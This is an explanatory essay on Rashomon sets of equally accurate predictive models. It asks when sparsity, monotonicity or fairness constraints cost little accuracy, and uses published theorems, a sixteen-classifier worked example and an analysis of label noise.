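# Whether a predictor can be made sparse, monotone or fair without losing accuracy

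## Equally accurate models and what a constraint asks of them

Statistical prediction uses past cases with known outcomes to guess the outcomes of new ones. A bank, for instance, uses records of which borrowers repaid their loans to build a rule that scores new applicants. On many such problems, a large number of different rules are almost equally accurate. Users often want a rule to have some property besides accuracy, such as being short enough to check by hand, never lowering a borrower's risk score for missing more payments, or approving men and women at equal rates. If one of the accurate rules has that property, they can choose it and lose almost no accuracy; otherwise they have to accept a less accurate rule to get it.

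### Prediction from labelled data

Each case in a dataset has features (age, income, number of late payments) and a label, which is the outcome that the rule should predict. A model, or classifier when the answer is yes or no, is a function that takes the features and returns a predicted label. A learning method chooses its model from a fixed collection, the hypothesis class. The class might contain all decision trees of depth five, where a decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the features, or it might contain all weighted sums of the features. To choose, the method needs a loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts. For yes/no labels the usual loss is the share of cases the model gets wrong. With n cases, features xᵢ and labels yᵢ:

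L(f) = (number of cases i with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

A flexible enough model can memorise the cases it learned from, so a low loss on them proves little. Analysts therefore fit the model on one part of the data, the training set, and measure its loss on a part they held back, the test set. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described a consulting project to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra. The 30,000 compounds of known structure were split at random into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. A decision tree built from a stock of 1,500 yes/no questions reached 95% accuracy both on the compounds with chlorine and on those without.

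### Breiman's Rashomon effect

In the same article, Breiman used "Rashomon effect" for the case where a class of functions contains "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. The name comes from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four people witness one incident and tell very different stories about it in court. His simplest illustration is a linear regression limited to five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations. Two have one variable in common and the third shares none with either, so each suggests a different account of which variables matter.

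Breiman saw the effect in other classes of model too. When he removed a random 2 or 3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

More recent data show the same pattern. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model to predict loan default from 23 credit-history features in data from the scoring company FICO. Average test accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest (many trees that vote) to 73.8% for an additive risk model that a person can read. Logistic regression, boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network fell in between. Each figure varied by roughly two or three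 points between test splits, so most of the gaps are too small to rank the methods. Still, the models used the features very differently. Scrambling one feature, an external risk estimate, raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive model by 1%.

Breiman meant this mainly as a warning to statisticians who infer causes from a single fitted equation. Because the models are equally accurate, users also have to choose among them on other grounds. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the practical question as "which accurate model should we choose?"

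### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

To make "about equally accurate" exact, one has to fix how much worse than the best a model may be. That amount is the tolerance, θ. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, define the Rashomon set of a hypothesis class F as every model in F whose training loss is within θ of the lowest:

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ }, where f\* has the lowest loss in F

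They define a second version that uses the loss over the whole population instead of the training loss. This version can't be computed in practice, because no one has data for the whole population.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that lies in this set. For a finite class it is |R(θ)| / |F|. For a class with continuous weights it is a ratio of volumes, or more generally the probability that a model drawn from a chosen distribution over F lands in the set. The ratio depends on the loss, the class and the dataset. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) shows how much it can vary with the dataset alone. The study drew linear models at random for three standard datasets and varied the tolerance from 0.1 to 2 points. On Adult and Health, most of the models fell inside the Rashomon set even at low tolerances, but on German Credit a substantial fraction stayed outside even at 2 points.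 The ratio matters because, under further assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model.

Models in the same Rashomon set can give different answers about the same person. When two yes/no classifiers disagree on a case, one of them is wrong. The share of cases on which a model in the set disagrees with the best one is therefore at most the sum of their losses, which is at most 2L(f\*) + θ. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, take this bound from earlier work by Marx and colleagues and note that it permits substantial disagreement even when the tolerance θ is small. With a negligible tolerance, an equally good model can differ from the best one on up to 20% of cases if the best loss is 10%, and on up to half if it is 25%. Approval rates by group are totals of individual predictions, so this much disagreement can allow them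 to differ widely too.

### The price of a constraint

A constraint is any property required of a model besides accuracy. Formally, it defines a subset C of the hypothesis class, containing the models that have the property. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) treat interpretability this way in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* because it has no agreed definition. Their approach would even allow a panel of human annotators to decide which models are interpretable, as long as the panel classifies every model as interpretable or not and its decisions do not depend on the training sample.

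The lowest loss in a subset can never be below the lowest loss in the whole class. The difference is the price of the constraint:

price(C) = (lowest loss in C) − (lowest loss in F)

For fairness, *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) uses the same definition, the error of the best fair classifier minus the error of the best unrestricted one, and notes that this difference never falls as the constraint tightens. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) traces a curve of the best performance at each level of interpretability for a given dataset and model class.

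A constraint is feasible when at least one model in the Rashomon set satisfies it, and this happens exactly when its price is no more than the tolerance. Suppose the price is at most θ. Then the best model in C has a loss within θ of the overall best, which places it in the Rashomon set. Now suppose that some model in the Rashomon set satisfies the constraint. Its loss is at most θ above the overall best, and the best model in C does at least as well, so the price is at most θ. (The argument assumes that C has a best model. In an infinite class the losses may approach a limit that no model reaches, and then the case where price and tolerance are exactly equal can go either way.)

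We can tell whether a model can be made fair without losing accuracy only after specifying a hypothesis class, a loss and a tolerance.

The accuracy lost to a constraint is also defined by comparing the best possible models with and without it, which learning methods do not always find. Breiman believed that simplicity and accuracy conflict. His evidence compared random forests with single trees grown by CART, a method he had helped to create. On a letter-recognition dataset the tree had a test error of 12.4% and the forest 3.4%; on a diabetes dataset the figures were 25.3% and 24.2%. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that CART splits and prunes by rules of thumb and does not minimise any overall loss, so a weak CART tree is poor evidence that every tree of its size is weak. The objection correctly shows that Breiman's gaps do not measure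 the accuracy lost by requiring a single tree, but it does not show that this loss is small. On letter recognition, a better search would have to cut the tree's error by nine percentage points to match the forest.

Dziugaite and colleagues separate the lowest loss a class of models can achieve from estimation error, the extra loss that comes from picking a model using a limited sample. A smaller class can have less estimation error, so a constraint that raises the lowest achievable loss may still lead to a learned model that does better on new cases.

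### Four constraints

**Sparsity** limits a model's size to at most k features, k leaves on a tree, or k non-zero weights in a sum. Langlade and colleagues give an example, a six-item scoring system that predicts credit-card default when the total exceeds 10 points. Two indicators of delayed payment add 5 points each. A third such indicator, a high payment amount, university education and being female add 2 points each. The system is simple enough that anyone can apply it by hand and see that it counts being female against the applicant.

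**Monotonicity** fixes the direction in which a feature may move the prediction. A model is monotone increasing in feature j if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x and x′ agree on every other feature and xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ; it is monotone decreasing if the first inequality is reversed. A weighted sum is always monotone in each feature, with the direction set by the sign of the weight, whereas a tree's prediction can rise, fall and rise again as a feature increases. Monotonicity is a much weaker requirement than linearity. For example, Rudin would want the predicted risk of reoffending to decline with age and then level off, which is monotone but far from linear.

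**Statistical parity** means equal rates of positive prediction across groups. Langlade and colleagues measure the departure from it as a difference:

(share of group 1 with a positive prediction) − (share of group 2 with a positive prediction)

For the scoring system above, with women as group 2, the difference is −0.046 on the training data, so the rate of predicted default is 4.6 percentage points higher for women. A constraint can require a difference of exactly zero or allow some difference. The "80 percent rule" in US hiring, for example, compares the two rates as a ratio.

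**Equal opportunity** applies the same comparison only to people whose true label is positive, such as applicants who would repay. A stricter condition, equalized odds, also requires equal rates among people whose true label is negative. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) stresses that a perfect predictor always meets equalized odds, and so it meets equal opportunity too. But it violates statistical parity if the groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group whose true label is positive.

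### An example with sixteen classifiers

We can count all of these quantities in a small invented dataset with two yes/no features, a and b, and 25 cases for each combination of them.

| Cell | Positives out of 25 | Errors if the prediction is "no" | Errors if the prediction is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

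A classifier assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the four cells, so the full hypothesis class has 2⁴ = 16 members. In the top and bottom rows, the right choice is obvious, and each wrong choice adds 15 errors. In the two middle rows, the labels are almost evenly split, and each wrong choice adds one error. The four classifiers that get both obvious cells right make 34 to 36 errors, and the other twelve make at least 49.

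Now let b mark which of two groups a case belongs to. The groups have 50 cases each, with 17 true positives where b = 0 and 33 where b = 1.

| Prediction is "yes" when | Errors in 100 | Features used | Selected, b = 0 / b = 1 | True positives selected, b = 0 / b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 34 | 1 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| a and b | 35 | 2 | 0% / 50% | 0% / 61% |
| a or b | 35 | 2 | 50% / 100% | 71% / 100% |
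| a | 36 | 1 | 50% / 50% | 71% / 61% |

At a tolerance of one percentage point (0.01), the Rashomon set contains three classifiers and the Rashomon ratio is 3/16. At two points, the set contains four classifiers and the ratio is 1/4. The set does not grow again until the tolerance reaches 15 points.

All four classifiers are monotone increasing in both features, so requiring monotonicity does not reduce accuracy. Neither does a limit of one feature, because the most accurate classifier, "b", uses only one. Six of the sixteen classifiers select the two groups at equal rates, but five of those make 50 errors or more. The sixth, "a", makes 36, compared with 34 for "b". Requiring parity therefore reduces accuracy by 2 points, so it is feasible at a tolerance of two points but not at one.

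Exact equal opportunity lowers accuracy far more. Only the two constant classifiers, "yes" to everyone and "no" to everyone, select true positives at the same rate in both groups, and each makes 50 errors, a loss of 16 points. If the constraint allows a gap of ten percentage points, "a" satisfies it with a gap just under ten, and the loss drops to 2 points.

Changing the loss can change these answers. If a missed positive counts as two errors, the best classifier is "a or b", with a total loss of 40, while "yes" to everyone scores 50, "b" 51 and "a" 54. The lowest-loss way to reach parity is now to select everyone, which adds 10 to the loss. The one-feature limit, which previously added nothing, now also adds 10.

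The hypothesis class matters just as much. If we return to the plain error count and remove b from the features, four classifiers remain. The best of them is "a", which already satisfies parity because a is equally common in both groups, so requiring parity no longer reduces accuracy. Nobody is better off, since the model chosen under parity is the same as before, with the same 36 errors. The accuracy loss disappeared only because the best unconstrained model got worse. A small loss therefore means little when the class was weak to begin with.

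Researchers also write the tolerance in different ways, and the differences can decide a borderline case:

- *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) multiplies the best value by 1 + ε instead of adding a fixed amount. Applied to the 34 errors here, a 5% margin stops at 35.7 and excludes "a", and a 6% margin admits it.
- Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, allow the loss to include a penalty for complexity, with a tolerance that typically corresponds to a drop in accuracy of 1 to 3%. With a penalty of two points per feature, a two-point tolerance would keep "b" and "a" and drop both two-feature classifiers.
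- *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) accepts any model whose mean squared error is within 15% of the best, a value taken from the middle of a stable stretch when the tolerance varied. That admitted 16 models on a housing dataset, all from one family of methods, and 27 on a wine dataset, from two.

None of these conventions is the correct one, though the amount of data limits how small a tolerance makes sense. In the example, "a" and "b" disagree on 50 cases, where "a" makes 26 errors and "b" makes 24. A fresh sample of a hundred cases could easily make "a" the more accurate of the two.

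## Why a large set of good models should contain a simple one

Finding the most accurate sparse model is usually much harder than finding an accurate complex one. For decision trees, rule lists and linear models with whole-number weights, the search is generally NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every dataset. Semenova and colleagues asked whether an analyst can tell before searching that an accurate simple model exists. They argue that such a model is likely to exist when the Rashomon set is large.

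### If one simple model is good enough

The argument compares a complex hypothesis class F₂ with a simpler, constrained class F₁ inside it. For example, F₂ might contain all linear models and F₁ only those with a few whole-number weights, or F₂ might contain boosted trees (weighted sums of many trees) and F₁ single trees.

Theorem 5 in their paper assumes that at least one simple model belongs to the true Rashomon set of F₂, the version based on loss over the whole population, with tolerance γ. The analyst doesn't have to know which model it is. Write L for population loss, L̂ for training loss, f₂\* for the best complex model, and f̂₁ for the simple model with the lowest training loss. If both classes are finite and no single case can add more than b to the loss, then with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of n training cases:

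L(f₂\*) − b√((ln|F₁| + ln(2/ε)) / 2n) ≤ L̂(f̂₁) ≤ L(f₂\*) + γ + b√(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

The right-hand inequality holds because the good simple model's training loss is probably close to its population loss, and f̂₁'s training loss is no higher. The left-hand inequality holds because F₁ is too small for any of its models to have a training loss much lower than its population loss, and none of them has a lower population loss than f₂\*.

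With 10,000 training cases, 100,000 simple models, b = 1 and ε = 1%, the two square-root terms are 2.9 and 1.5 percentage points, so on new cases f̂₁ loses at most γ plus 4.4 points compared with the best complex model. With 1,000 training cases, the limit is γ plus 14 points, which is too loose to be much use.

### A random draw of simple models

Theorem 5 assumes the thing an analyst would most like to know. Theorem 6 describes a situation in which the assumption probably holds. Suppose F₁ is a random draw from F₂, and a share R of F₂ lies in the true Rashomon set. One draw misses the set with probability 1 − R, so all of them miss it with probability at most (1 − R) to the power |F₁|. This is no more than ε when

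R ≥ 1 − ε^(1/|F₁|)

Semenova and colleagues give the ratio needed for Theorem 5's bound to hold with 99% probability, counting both the draw of models and the draw of data:

| Simple models in F₁ | Rashomon ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0053% |
| 10,000 | 0.053% |
| 1,000 | 0.53% |

The proof behind these numbers doesn't use simplicity, so any 100,000 models drawn at random would do. Semenova and colleagues call the random draw artificial, but defend it by arguing that some simple classes may be spread through a complex class about as evenly as a random sample. In *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, Coupkova and Boutin (2024) extend the result to infinite classes and conclude that, when the ratio is large, one can learn by drawing some classifiers at random and keeping the best. In one of their examples, a straight line has to separate two bell-shaped clouds of points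 in the plane, and the ratio never falls below about 0.18. At that ratio, 24 random lines include a good one with 99% probability.

The models that satisfy a real constraint are not a random sample of all models. In the sixteen-classifier example of the previous section, three classifiers are within one point of the best and six select the two groups at equal rates. Six classifiers drawn at random would include at least one of those three with probability 79%, but the six with equal selection rates include none of them.

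### Covers and packings

Theorem 7 replaces the random draw with an assumption about distances between models. For yes/no classifiers, a natural distance is the share of cases on which two models disagree. For models that output a number, it could be the average or root mean square difference between their predictions. F₁ covers a set of models at radius δ if every model in the set is within δ of a simple model. A 2δ-packing is a collection of models that are all more than 2δ from one another, and the packing number of a set is the size of the largest such packing it contains.

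By the theorem, if F₁ covers the Rashomon set at radius δ, then the set contains at least as many simple models as its 2δ-packing number. The proof matches each member of the largest packing to a simple model within δ of it. Members of the packing are more than 2δ apart, so no simple model can be within δ of two of them, and the matched models are all different.

Suppose, for example, that a feature takes values evenly between 0 and 1, and each model predicts "yes" above some threshold. The distance between two models is the gap between their thresholds. The simple models have thresholds at multiples of 0.1, so they cover the class at radius 0.05. If thresholds from 0.31 to 0.76 are within tolerance, the packing number at 2δ = 0.1 is five. One such packing is 0.31, 0.42, 0.53, 0.64 and 0.75, whose simple neighbours are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

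However, 0.3 is outside the Rashomon set, so the set contains only four simple models. The proof shows that the simple models are close to good models, but they may not be good themselves. We can limit how much worse they are if the loss is K-Lipschitz, meaning that two models at distance d never differ in loss by more than K × d. A simple model within δ of the Rashomon set then has a loss at most θ + Kδ above the best. To guarantee that the simple models are in the set, we can count the packing only among models whose loss is at most θ − Kδ above the best.

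The published theorem requires the Lipschitz condition to hold on every case. Yes/no errors do not usefully meet it, because even if two classifiers disagree on only a small share of cases, one has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1 on each of those cases. To show that a simple model exists, it is enough for the average loss to meet the condition. The share of errors does so with K = 1, since each disagreement changes the error count by at most one.

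Theorem 7 also bounds the gap between training and population loss for the simple models it proves to exist. The bound depends on the Rademacher complexity of F₁, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. A simple class fits them less well than a complex one, so its training losses are a more reliable guide to its population losses.

### How well small models cover large ones

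Whether the theorem is useful depends on δ. Semenova and colleagues collect results from approximation theory that give δ for particular pairs of classes. On the interval from −1 to 1, for instance, a polynomial of degree six can match x¹⁰ to within 0.022. A function that takes only N different values can match any function with outputs between 0 and 1 to within 1/(2N), so with ten values the error is at most 0.05.

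That last result allows the regions where the function is constant to have any shape, whereas a decision tree has to build its regions from cuts on one feature at a time. For a fixed division of a d-dimensional cube into N regions, the error limit in the same collection shrinks only as N^(−1/d), so halving it with ten features takes 1,024 times as many regions.

Rudin and colleagues nevertheless say that the closeness assumption "generally holds", with sparse trees covering deeper ones. They add that any boosted collection of trees is equivalent to a single tree. That single tree is deeper than the ones it replaces, though, so it need not be sparse. Shallow trees also cannot closely cover every deep tree. For example, a deep tree might use ten yes/no features, with all combinations equally common, and predict "yes" when an odd number of them are "yes". In a tree of depth nine or less, every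 leaf is reached without checking at least one feature, so the deep tree predicts "yes" for exactly half the cases in that leaf. Every such shallow tree therefore disagrees with the deep one on 50% of cases.

The covering assumption is therefore a claim about which models fit real data well. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, an earlier version of the paper, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify across the methods and datasets used in practice, so they ran an experiment instead.

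### The experiment on 38 datasets

On 38 classification datasets from a public repository, Semenova and colleagues ran five learning methods: logistic regression, CART, random forests, gradient boosted trees and support vector machines (which can separate classes with curved boundaries). They treated the first two methods as simple and the combined class of all five as complex. Nobody can measure the Rashomon set of that combined class, so they measured the set for decision trees of depth seven instead. A tree belonged to the set if its training loss was within five percentage points of the lowest that any of the five methods reached.

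There are far too many depth-seven trees to list, so the researchers sampled 250,000 for each of the five or ten splits of each dataset. They chose the questions in each tree at random, then gave each of its 128 leaves the label the training data supported. A tree with random labels would match that labelling with probability (1/2)¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by multiplying this probability by the share of sampled trees that came within tolerance.

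This explains the tiny ratios they report. They call a ratio large if it is on the order of 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent, and small if it is 10⁻⁴⁰ percent or less. The highest ratio the method can produce is 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷ percent, when every sampled tree is within tolerance. Three datasets reached it. A large ratio means that at least about 3% of the sampled trees were within tolerance, and a small one means that roughly one in 3,000 or fewer were. Fifteen datasets had large ratios, and 13 others had no sampled trees within tolerance.

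The ratios are useful for ranking datasets but not as absolute values. The method considers only one labelling for each choice of questions, and many others may be just as accurate. For example, if no training case reaches a leaf, changing the leaf's label gives a different tree with the same training loss, so ten empty leaves would multiply the count by 1,024. We also can't use these ratios in Theorem 6, because even at the highest one, F₁ would need about 2 × 10³⁹ randomly drawn models to reach the 99% guarantee.

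On the datasets with large ratios, the five methods had training accuracies within about five points of each other, and each method's test accuracy was within about five points of its training accuracy. Across all 38 datasets, Semenova and colleagues found none with a large ratio on which the methods performed differently. This fits the theory, but part of the result is nearly guaranteed. If trees with random questions often come within five points of the best method, we should expect CART to do so too, because it chooses its questions to fit the data. The good results for logistic regression are more informative, since it doesn't use trees.

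A large ratio can also have a trivial cause. If predicting the more common label for everyone is within five points of the best method, every sampled tree with well-chosen leaf labels does at least as well as that constant prediction in training, so the ratio reaches its maximum. The Rashomon set then contains the constant model, which is very simple, monotone and treats all groups alike, but does not distinguish between individual cases.

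The converse did not hold. In telling handwritten 4s from 9s, no sampled tree was within tolerance, but all five methods were accurate and did well on test data. On other datasets with small ratios, the methods differed widely or did much worse on new cases. Semenova and colleagues suggest that the amount of data and the quality of the features also matter.

This weakens the paper's practical advice to run several methods and take similar performance as a sign that the Rashomon set is large and a simple model is worth searching for. The experiment supports inferring similar performance from a large ratio, but the advice relies on the reverse inference. The advice may still be good, because if logistic regression or a single tree is among the methods that do well, the analyst already has a fairly simple, accurate model and can try to make it smaller.

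### What changes the ratio

The Rashomon ratio can change greatly even when the available simple models stay the same. The ratio fell when Semenova and colleagues added columns of random noise to a breast-cancer dataset, because the class then included many useless trees, and it rose when they added copies of useful features. In both cases, every simple model from the original class was still available with the same loss.

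The ratio also depends on the class of models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that it fell on 14 datasets as tree depth increased from one to seven. For infinite classes, the ratio also depends on how the models are weighted, a choice Coupkova and Boutin describe as largely arbitrary. Using two-layer neural networks with random starting weights, they obtained a lower bound of about 10⁻¹⁰ on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. The tree experiment had given about 10⁻⁴⁰ on a version of the same data.

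Volume is also a poor guide to distance when models have many parameters. If the class is a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions and the Rashomon set is a ball of radius ½ inside it, the Rashomon ratio is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Yet the set must contain a simple model if every model in the class is within ½ of a simple one. A long, thin set could have a greater volume and contain no simple model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) makes the related point that the ratio measures the proportion of models that reach a given performance but does not describe the structure or geometry of the set.

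### Monotone and fair models

In the 2019 version of their paper, Semenova and colleagues suggested that a large Rashomon set may also contain monotone models and fair ones. Theorem 7 would support this if monotone or fair models covered the complex class, but in general they do not.

A staircase with ten equal steps approximates the function 1 − x, for x between 0 and 1, with a root-mean-square error of 0.029. With 100 steps the error is 0.0029, and adding more steps can make it as small as we like. But if the approximation g must never decrease, the error is at least √(1/12), or about 0.29. This is because subtracting g from 1 − x can only make the downward slope steeper, so the difference varies at least as much as 1 − x, whose variance is 1/12. The constant ½ has exactly this error, and no other non-decreasing function is closer, however complicated it is. If the labels follow 1 − x exactly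 and the loss is the mean squared error, this constraint raises the lowest possible loss from 0 to 1/12, or about 0.083.

Statistical parity creates similar gaps. If a classifier's selection rates for two equally large groups differ by 20 percentage points, it disagrees on at least 10% of cases with every classifier that satisfies parity.

We can still use the idea behind Theorem 7 for any constraint by measuring the distance from the best model f\* to the constrained subset C. Let g be the model in C that is closest to f\*. The best model in C has a loss no higher than g's, and the Lipschitz condition limits how much worse g can be than f\*. Therefore:

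price(C) ≤ L(g) − L(f\*) ≤ K × distance(f\*, C)

A constraint is feasible whenever this distance is at most θ/K. Semenova and colleagues prove this for simple models in a supplement to the 2019 version. The condition does not depend on the size of the Rashomon set, so if simple models cover the class at radius δ, requiring simplicity raises the loss by at most Kδ even when the set is small. A larger set can contain more simple models, and it may contain one even when the closest simple model to f\* is too far away for the bound to guarantee it.

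Rudin's argument for simplicity requires that the outcomes be noisy enough to produce many good models and that the simpler class approximate the complex one well. When both conditions hold, a large ratio is a reasonable sign that a sparse model will be accurate. When a constraint fails the second condition, the ratio may not indicate whether the constrained model will be accurate. Semenova and colleagues prove that in ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) the ratio depends on the features and not on the labels. If y rises with x in one dataset, reversing the sign of every y therefore produces a second dataset with the same ratio. Requiring predictions never to fall as x rises loses no accuracy on the first dataset but may lose a great deal on the second.

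A large Rashomon ratio does not guarantee a fair model. At a tolerance of 15 points, six of the sixteen classifiers are in the Rashomon set, a ratio of 37.5%, but none satisfies exact equal opportunity. A constraint can also be met when the ratio is small. At zero tolerance, the set contains only the classifier "b", which is monotone and uses one feature. Even when a set contains fair models, an analyst who picks an arbitrary model from it may not get a fair one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model drawn at random from the set can be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one.

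The distance condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can greatly overstate the loss of accuracy. The classifier "b" selects nobody in one group and everybody in the other, so any classifier that satisfies parity disagrees with it on at least 50 of the 100 cases. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 50 points. The actual loss is 2 points, because "a" disagrees with "b" only on cases whose labels are split almost evenly.

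## How noise in the outcomes makes good models numerous

In the sixteen-classifier example, "a" and "b" are almost equally accurate because they disagree only on cases whose labels split almost evenly. Predictions about people involve many cases like this. Whether a released prisoner reoffends or a borrower defaults depends partly on events after the prediction, such as finding a job or falling ill. Such events create label noise, the part of the outcome that the features cannot predict.

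### What it costs to change a prediction

Write η(x) for the probability that a case with features x has a positive outcome. Predicting "yes" for it is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting "no" is wrong with probability η(x). The best possible classifier, f\*, therefore predicts "yes" whenever η(x) is above ½, and the opposite prediction raises the chance of an error by |2η(x) − 1|. Averaging over all cases gives an identity that Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, take as their starting point:

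L(f) − L(f\*) = average of |2η(x) − 1| over all cases, counting 0 where f(x) = f\*(x)

In the two middle rows of the example, η is 0.52 and 0.48, so changing a prediction adds only 0.04 errors per case. In the outer rows, η is 0.2 and 0.8, so changing a prediction adds 0.6.

Two datasets can have the same best achievable error but different numbers of good models. Suppose that in one dataset every case has η equal to 0.2 or 0.8, and that in another 60% of cases are certain and 40% are exact toss-ups. The best classifier errs on 20% of cases in both. In the first dataset, changing its prediction on a tenth of the cases raises the error by six percentage points. In the second, changing its prediction on any or all of the toss-ups leaves the error the same.

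Audibert and Tsybakov limit the number of near-toss-ups with a margin condition, which requires the share of cases with η within t of ½, excluding exact toss-ups, to be at most C × t^α for some constants C and α. If η is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, α is 1, and a classifier can change its answer on the 14% of cases nearest to ½ while losing one percentage point of accuracy. A larger α means fewer near-toss-ups, and Audibert and Tsybakov prove that learning methods can then approach the best classifier faster. So the best classifier is easiest to identify on datasets where few others are nearly as accurate.

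Toss-ups quickly multiply the number of good models. If they fall into 20 groups that a model can treat separately, there are 2²⁰ ways to label them, or about a million. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* shows more generally that, for large datasets, the size of the Rashomon set grows exponentially with the number of records, at a rate that increases with the tolerance.

### Random flips shrink every gap

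Now suppose that chance reverses each label with probability ρ, below ½, whatever the features are. A model that was right about a case becomes wrong with probability ρ, and a model that was wrong stays wrong with probability 1 − ρ. Its expected loss on the noisy labels is therefore

L_ρ(f) = (1 − ρ)L(f) + ρ(1 − L(f)) = (1 − 2ρ)L(f) + ρ

The ρ at the end is the same for every model, so it cancels when we compare two of them, and the noise multiplies every difference in loss by 1 − 2ρ. At ρ = 0.2, a model with a 10% loss on clean labels has a 26% loss on noisy ones, and a model with a 15% loss has 29%, so the gap falls from five points to three. The order of the models stays the same, but more of them come within a fixed tolerance. The models within a tolerance of θ on the noisy labels are the same ones that fall within θ/(1 − 2ρ) on the clean labels.

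The effect on users depends on where the flips happen. If the outcomes are random, the two models' error rates really do differ by three points. If the flips happen only in the recording, for instance through clerical errors, the worse model's error rate on what actually happened is still five points higher. The records alone do not show which is the case. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. If 38.5% were wrong, a model that looks one point worse than the best would be more than four points worse on the correct labels.

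Recording errors do more damage when their rate differs between groups. Suppose the labels are correct for one group but flipped 30% of the time for another. Extra mistakes about the second group then raise the measured error rate only 40% as much as extra mistakes about the first. A model that loses five points of overall accuracy through mistakes about the second group will look only two points worse than the best model. It will therefore score better than a model that loses three points through mistakes about the first group, even though it is less accurate.

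Whether noise lets more models qualify also depends on how the analyst sets the tolerance. Flips reduce the best model's advantage over a constant prediction by the same factor as every other gap, so an analyst who accepts any model that keeps 95% of that advantage would accept the same models at every flip rate. For numerical outcomes and squared error, random noise with mean zero adds the same amount to every model's expected loss, so the gaps do not shrink. A fixed tolerance then admits the same models, while a tolerance set as a percentage of the best model's loss admits more.

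### From noise to a simpler class

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* describes an indirect effect of noise, which works through the analyst's decisions. Noise raises the variance of the loss, so training results predict performance on new cases less reliably. The analyst notices this and moves to a simpler hypothesis class, where a larger share of the models is good.

The paper proves the claim about variance. The loss on a single case is 0 or 1, so its variance is L(1 − L), which is largest when L = ½. Flips push every loss towards ½, and the variance becomes

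(1 − 2ρ)² L(1 − L) + ρ(1 − ρ)

For any fixed model with a loss below ½, the variance of the loss rises steadily with ρ, the probability that a label is flipped. A model with a 10% loss on clean labels has a variance of 0.09 on those labels and 0.19 at ρ = 0.2. Similar results have been proved for flip rates that vary from case to case and for two bell-shaped clusters of cases that move closer together.

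To connect variance with performance on new cases, they bound the gap between population loss and training loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the true Rashomon set R satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) ln(|R|/δ) + √((2σ²/n) ln(|R|/δ))

where n is the number of training cases and σ² is the largest variance of the loss in the set. With 1,000 cases, 10,000 models in the set and δ = 1%, raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the limit from 5.9 to 8.2 points. With 100,000 cases the higher limit is only 0.7 points. Noise therefore gives an analyst a strong reason to simplify when data are scarce and much less reason when they are plentiful.

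A higher limit on the gap does not mean that the gap itself is larger, so the researchers measured it. They added label noise to four real datasets and trained CART trees of a fixed depth. The gap between training and validation accuracy widened as the noise increased. When they used cross-validation (repeated training on one part of the data and testing on the rest) to set the depth, the best trees were shallower on noisier data. With boosting, the best combination likewise had fewer trees as noise increased.

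The last step relies on the finding, mentioned in the previous section, that the Rashomon ratio is higher for shallower trees. The researchers found the same for linear models with fewer non-zero weights, bringing the total to 19 datasets. They also prove the result for fully grown trees, where every branch reaches the full depth. The proof assumes that in each leaf of every good tree, correctly classified cases outnumber misclassified ones by at least a share θ of the whole dataset. With θ at the 5% tolerance used in their experiments, the 32 leaves of a tree of depth five would require 160% of the data, so the proof cannot apply at that depth or beyond, although the measured ratio kept falling.

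### The analyst's part and the data's part

Much of the rise in the last step comes from counting. With ten yes/no features, there are 42 trees of depth one or less, 14,442 of depth two or less, and about 1.08 billion of depth three or less. Moving from depth three to depth two therefore shrinks the class by a factor of about 75,000. Even if only one in a thousand of the good trees rema​in, the ratio rises 75-fold. No tree becomes more accurate, and the loss from requiring a simple model, compared with the best tree of depth three, stays the same. The analyst does get a lower estimation error, because a smaller class leaves less room to fit the noise.

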